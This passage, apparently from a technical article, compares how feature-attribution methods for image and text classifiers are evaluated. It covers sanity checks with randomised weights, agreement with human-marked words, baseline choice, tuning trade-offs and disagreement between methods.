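| Gradient × input | 0.690 | 0.620 | 0.067 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.709 | 0.612 | 0.024 |
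| Integrated gradients, 16 Gaussian references | 0.851 | 0.400 | 0.207 |

Deconvolution finds the object in 78% of photographs, but its map for "goldfinch" is practically the same as its map for any other class, so it can't show why the network predicted one class over another. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the guided-backpropagation scores, has the best pointing-game result in the table, but its maps also change little with the class.

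A low similarity doesn't show that a method is good, because random numbers would also differ from one class to the next. Nobody knows how similar the two maps should be, since a beak may be evidence for several kinds of bird. Part of the similarity comes from the reference input. Gradient × input multiplies both maps by the same photograph, which may be why its similarity is 0.620, compared with 0.484 for the plain gradient.

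### A correct map that looks wrong

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives an example in which the more plausible map is wrong. Sturmfels and colleagues altered MNIST's handwritten digits so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the label. Brightness is 255 × y/9 for digit y, so the corner is black for a 0, white for a 9 and grey for the digits in between. A network trained on these images was more than 99% accurate. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

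Expected gradients, with training images as references, highlighted the corner. A smoothed edge detector, which doesn't use the network, traced the digit. Most people would prefer the edge detector's map, and it would also score higher in a pointing game that used the digit's outline, but a developer looking for a shortcut needs the expected gradients map.

The choice of baseline matters here too. In an image of a 0, the corner is black, so integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the corner a score of zero. The map would miss the shortcut for that digit, and so might look more sensible.

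### Words marked by people

For text, several data sets include words that people marked as the reasons for a label. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used three of them:

- e-SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", people marked "holds a stick" and "empty-handed".
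- Film reviews averaging 835 tokens, of which people marked about 56.
- Tweets averaging 20 tokens, of which people marked about 10 as showing the sentiment.

They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network five times on each data set, from different random starting points. They tested the plain gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, occlusion, sampled Shapley values and LIME. For the three gradient methods, they combined the numbers for each token in two ways, by the mean and by the L2 norm. They did not test integrated gradients or DeepLIFT.

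They measured agreement with people by average precision. At each marked word in a method's ranking, they calculated the share of words up to and including that word that were marked, then averaged these shares. If the marked words come first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average is 0.83. A random ranking scores 0.573 on the tweets but 0.079 on the reviews, where marked words are rare, so scores from different data sets aren't comparable.

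Agreement with people was one of five properties. For faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues replaced 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens with a mask token, highest scores first, and took the area under the curve of the model's performance. Confidence error measures how badly the scores predict the model's confidence. The two consistency measures check whether similar activity inside the network goes with similar attributions, either across networks reading the same text or across texts read by the same network. These are the results for BERT on tweets:

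| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Faithfulness test (lower is better) | Confidence error (lower is better) | Consistency across networks (higher is better) | Consistency across texts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.774 | 37.0 | 0.086 | 0.292 | 0.247 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 42.2 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.413 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.726 | 39.3 | 0.086 | 0.293 | 0.255 |
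| Plain gradient, mean | 0.725 | 39.2 | 0.085 | 0.294 | 0.253 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.716 | 53.0 | 0.073 | 0.259 | 0.308 |
| Occlusion | 0.710 | 52.2 | 0.085 | 0.255 | 0.235 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.620 | 55.5 | 0.085 | −0.010 | 0.193 |
| Random scores | 0.573 | 56.5 | 0.092 | 0.003 | 0.121 |

Gradient × input with the L2 norm ranks first on agreement with people and on faithfulness, but it is no better than most other methods at indicating confidence. Shapley sampling is best at that, probably because it computes its scores from changes in the model's output. LIME ranks second on agreement with people, but it is much less consistent across networks than most other methods in the table.

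On the convolutional network, the first two columns can rank methods in opposite orders. Shapley sampling agreed well with people on the tweets, scoring 0.789, but its faithfulness score when words were masked was 64.7, worse than the 56.5 of random scores. Guided backpropagation with the mean scored 0.501 for agreement with people, which was worse than random, but its faithfulness score of 44.9 was better than random.

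The results for Shapley sampling and occlusion in the faithfulness column are odd. Both methods score words by removing them, yet they score close to random or worse on a test that also removes words. Atanasova and colleagues replaced removed words with a value of zero for occlusion but with a mask token in the test. This mismatch may explain some of the poor scores, though probably not a result worse than random.

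The two measures also gave different results on film reviews. With BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient scored 0.188 on agreement with people, more than twice the score for random attributions. On the faithfulness test it scored 49.0 and random attributions scored 49.3, a negligible difference given that results varied by about 9 points between training runs.

How the numbers for each token were combined mattered as much as the method, as Bastings and colleagues also found with planted shortcuts. But in their experiments the mean of the plain gradient did far worse than its L2 norm, whereas here the two were almost equal, at 0.614 and 0.615 for BERT on e-SNLI. This would happen if the software here took absolute values before averaging, so "the mean of the gradient" may refer to different calculations in the two studies.

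Atanasova and colleagues rescaled the scores for the five properties and averaged them. A gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of network and data set, and they conclude that such methods are best overall. The average gives agreement with people the same weight as faithfulness, so a developer looking for spurious cues would do better to read each property's scores separately.

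They also computed attributions for untrained networks with random weights. For the LSTM on film reviews, the gradient's agreement with people was 0.108 after training and 0.106 without it, compared with 0.079 for random scores. On e-SNLI it was 0.502 after training and 0.411 without it, compared with 0.297 for random scores, so more than half of the improvement over random scores didn't depend on training. The cause could be as simple as the position of the marked words, if an untrained LSTM responds more to some positions than to others.

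### Replacing the weights with random ones

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this comparison into a test. If a method's map hardly changes when random numbers replace the trained weights, the map can't be showing what the network learned. They applied the test to an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and to smaller networks trained on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing. They randomised the layers block by block, starting at the output, until no trained weights were left, and compared each new map with the original.

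The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the model was randomised, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that guided backpropagation and deconvolution seem to partly reconstruct the input. This would also explain why deconvolution gives the same map for every class.

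With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began.

A small example shows how both can be true. Take an image with four black pixels (0) and four white ones (1), and two linear models. On the white pixels, the trained model has weights 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the random model has 1, −2, 2 and −1. With a reference of zero, integrated gradients gives each white pixel its weight as a score and each black pixel zero, whatever its weight. The rank correlation between the two models' scores is 0 with the signs and 0.78 when the signs are ignored. The models have nothing in common on the white pixels, so the similarity comes from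 the black pixels, which score zero in both.

The result therefore depends on the reference. With mid-grey (0.5), every pixel differs from the reference by the same amount, so the absolute scores depend only on the weights and the input is no longer visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues found that the input was particularly visible in maps for MNIST, whose images are mostly black background. People who look at unsigned maps would be misled most, since those maps keep the shape of the digit.

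In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed considerably from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

A method that passes either test may still be unfaithful, because a list of random numbers would pass too. It is more debatable whether failing is always a fault. An untrained convolutional network still responds to the structure of an image, as Adebayo and colleagues show with a one-layer network. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the neighbouring ReLUs are active. The pattern of activity is the same throughout an even area but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the map even when the weights are random. Such a map may correctly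 describe how the untrained network responds.

Sturmfels and colleagues built a second version of MNIST as a counterexample, scattering noise across each image so that the noise's brightness encoded the label. A trained network was more than 99% accurate and an untrained one performed at chance, yet expected gradients gave similar maps for both. This is because the trained network's map shows the scattered noise that encodes the label, and an untrained network's map also looks like scattered noise. They admit that they designed the data to produce this result, but argue that nobody knows in advance how different the two maps should be.

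*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the images. It used pictures containing two objects and trained one network to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to recognise, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

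The two results for guided backpropagation are compatible. A network trained only to recognise digits probably passes on little information about other shapes, so a method that shows what the network passes on would highlight the digit. The method could still produce the same map for every class. It might help a developer learn which parts of the picture the network processes, but not why it predicted "goldfinch" rather than "canary".

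Some newer methods for transformers also produce partly similar maps after the model is randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* compared maps from before and after complete randomisation of a vision transformer. The untuned form of the paper's own method, which is equivalent to a version of LRP, had a rank correlation of 0.454 between the two sets of maps, the highest of all the methods tested.

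### Tuning for the object or for the model

Many attribution methods have adjustable settings, and the best settings depend on what the test measures. *Playing the Network Backward* tuned each method twice, once for locating the object and once for faithfulness. It tried 2,021 configurations in total on 50 validation images and ran the selected ones on 565 others. It tuned established methods the same way as its own, so its own method had no advantage from being the only one tuned.

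The main results use the settings chosen for locating the object. For comparison, the table includes one row with untuned settings. The last column shows the results of a deletion test on the first 20% of pixels.

| Method | Attribution inside the outline (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 |
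| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| The paper's method, untuned | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| The paper's method, tuned to locate the object | 0.711 | 7.48 |

Tuning raised the share inside the outline from 0.509 to 0.711, the best in the comparison, but made the deletion score worse. With the settings chosen for faithfulness, the deletion score was 6.78, still worse than AttnLRP's. The tuned maps were also less stable. The measure of how much an attribution can change when the input changes slightly rose from 0.166 to 0.729.

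Much of this is due to one setting, the temperature, which controls how widely the method spreads credit as it works back through the network. In tests that changed only the temperature, the share inside the outline fell from 0.723 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.461 at a temperature of 1. The wider maps also included surroundings that the network used. If a network recognises goldfinches partly by the foliage, the map will not show this when the method is tuned to keep its scores on the bird.

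A paper could present the new method as the best by reporting only the first column, or AttnLRP by reporting only the second. *Playing the Network Backward* reports both and says that the LRP rules remain more faithful.

### How much the methods disagree

Data scientists often run several methods on the same prediction and find that the rankings differ. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method per prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods could not be compared. Most compared the top five to ten features, along with their order and signs.

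Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose two methods list these four words first for a film review:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | great (+) | great (+) |
| 2 | dull (−) | dull (+) |
| 3 | plot (+) | ending (−) |
| 4 | ending (−) | slow (−) |

Three of the four words appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Rank agreement is 0.5, because only "great" and "dull" have the same position in both. Sign agreement is also 0.5, because only "great" and "ending" have the same sign in both. Signed rank agreement is 0.25, because only "great" matches in both position and sign. Two other measures compare the order of all the features, or of a chosen set. The first is rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. The second is the share of pairs of features that both methods put in the same order.

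Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. For methods that rely on sampling, they used either enough samples for the scores to settle or far more than earlier work recommended, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement.

The methods disagreed strongly on an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. Rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's average rank correlation with the other five methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

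On ImageNet photographs, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP scored super-pixels on a ResNet-18 and had a rank correlation of 0.898, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001. The higher correlation doesn't mean that LIME and KernelSHAP are more reliable, because the two methods differ mainly in how they weight the masks. Their super-pixels also came from existing outlines of objects, which usually divide a photograph into only a few parts, and methods agree more easily on the order of a few parts than of 50,000 pixels.

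The third kind of data was tabular. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features and labels each as at high or low risk of reoffending. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed more.

The same division appears in the linear model 2a + 5b at (4, 1) with a reference of zero, where the two groups rank the features in opposite orders because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because this amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is true of the linear example, but it is less convincing when two methods use the same reference and one has too few samples or a software fault.

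Agreement between methods is weak evidence that their attributions are correct, because the methods can share the same flaw. Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both multiply by the pixel value, so they assign zero attribution to a black border encoded as zeros, even if the classifier relies on nothing else.

### What practitioners do about it

Krishna and colleagues then asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, what they would do when two attribution methods disagreed. Each participant saw five pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network, and the pairs were selected for strong disagreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose one of the two methods or say that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient × input in 7.0%.

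Their explanations fell into three main groups. In 33%, participants said that one method was inherently better because of its theory or because its paper was more recent. In 32%, they said that one attribution matched their intuition better. In 23%, they said that LIME and SHAP were the methods to use for tabular data. None of these reasons involves checking the attribution against the network or concerns the reference input.

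Relying on intuition is particularly risky with a network like this. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data. Someone relying on intuition might have rejected the same attribution as implausible and missed any bias. The pattern could also have come from the method's built-in reference of zero, because a prior-crime count of zero then receives no attribution. Running the network with a different race or a different number of prior crimes would help distinguish these explanations.

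Of the 14 participants who met such conflicts in their own work, half settled them by rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the easiest one to use, and five had no clear way to settle them. The sample is small, and Krishna and colleagues recruited through mailing lists for people interested in explanation methods, so other developers may be less aware of the problem.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes changing the model instead, by adding agreement between attribution methods to the training objective. A developer can then set how much disagreement to accept. This can spare users conflicting explanations, but it doesn't help explain a classifier already in use, because the training produces a different one. It also rewards agreement whether or not the attributions are right, so two methods that share an unsuitable baseline could agree perfectly and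 both miss the feature that matters.
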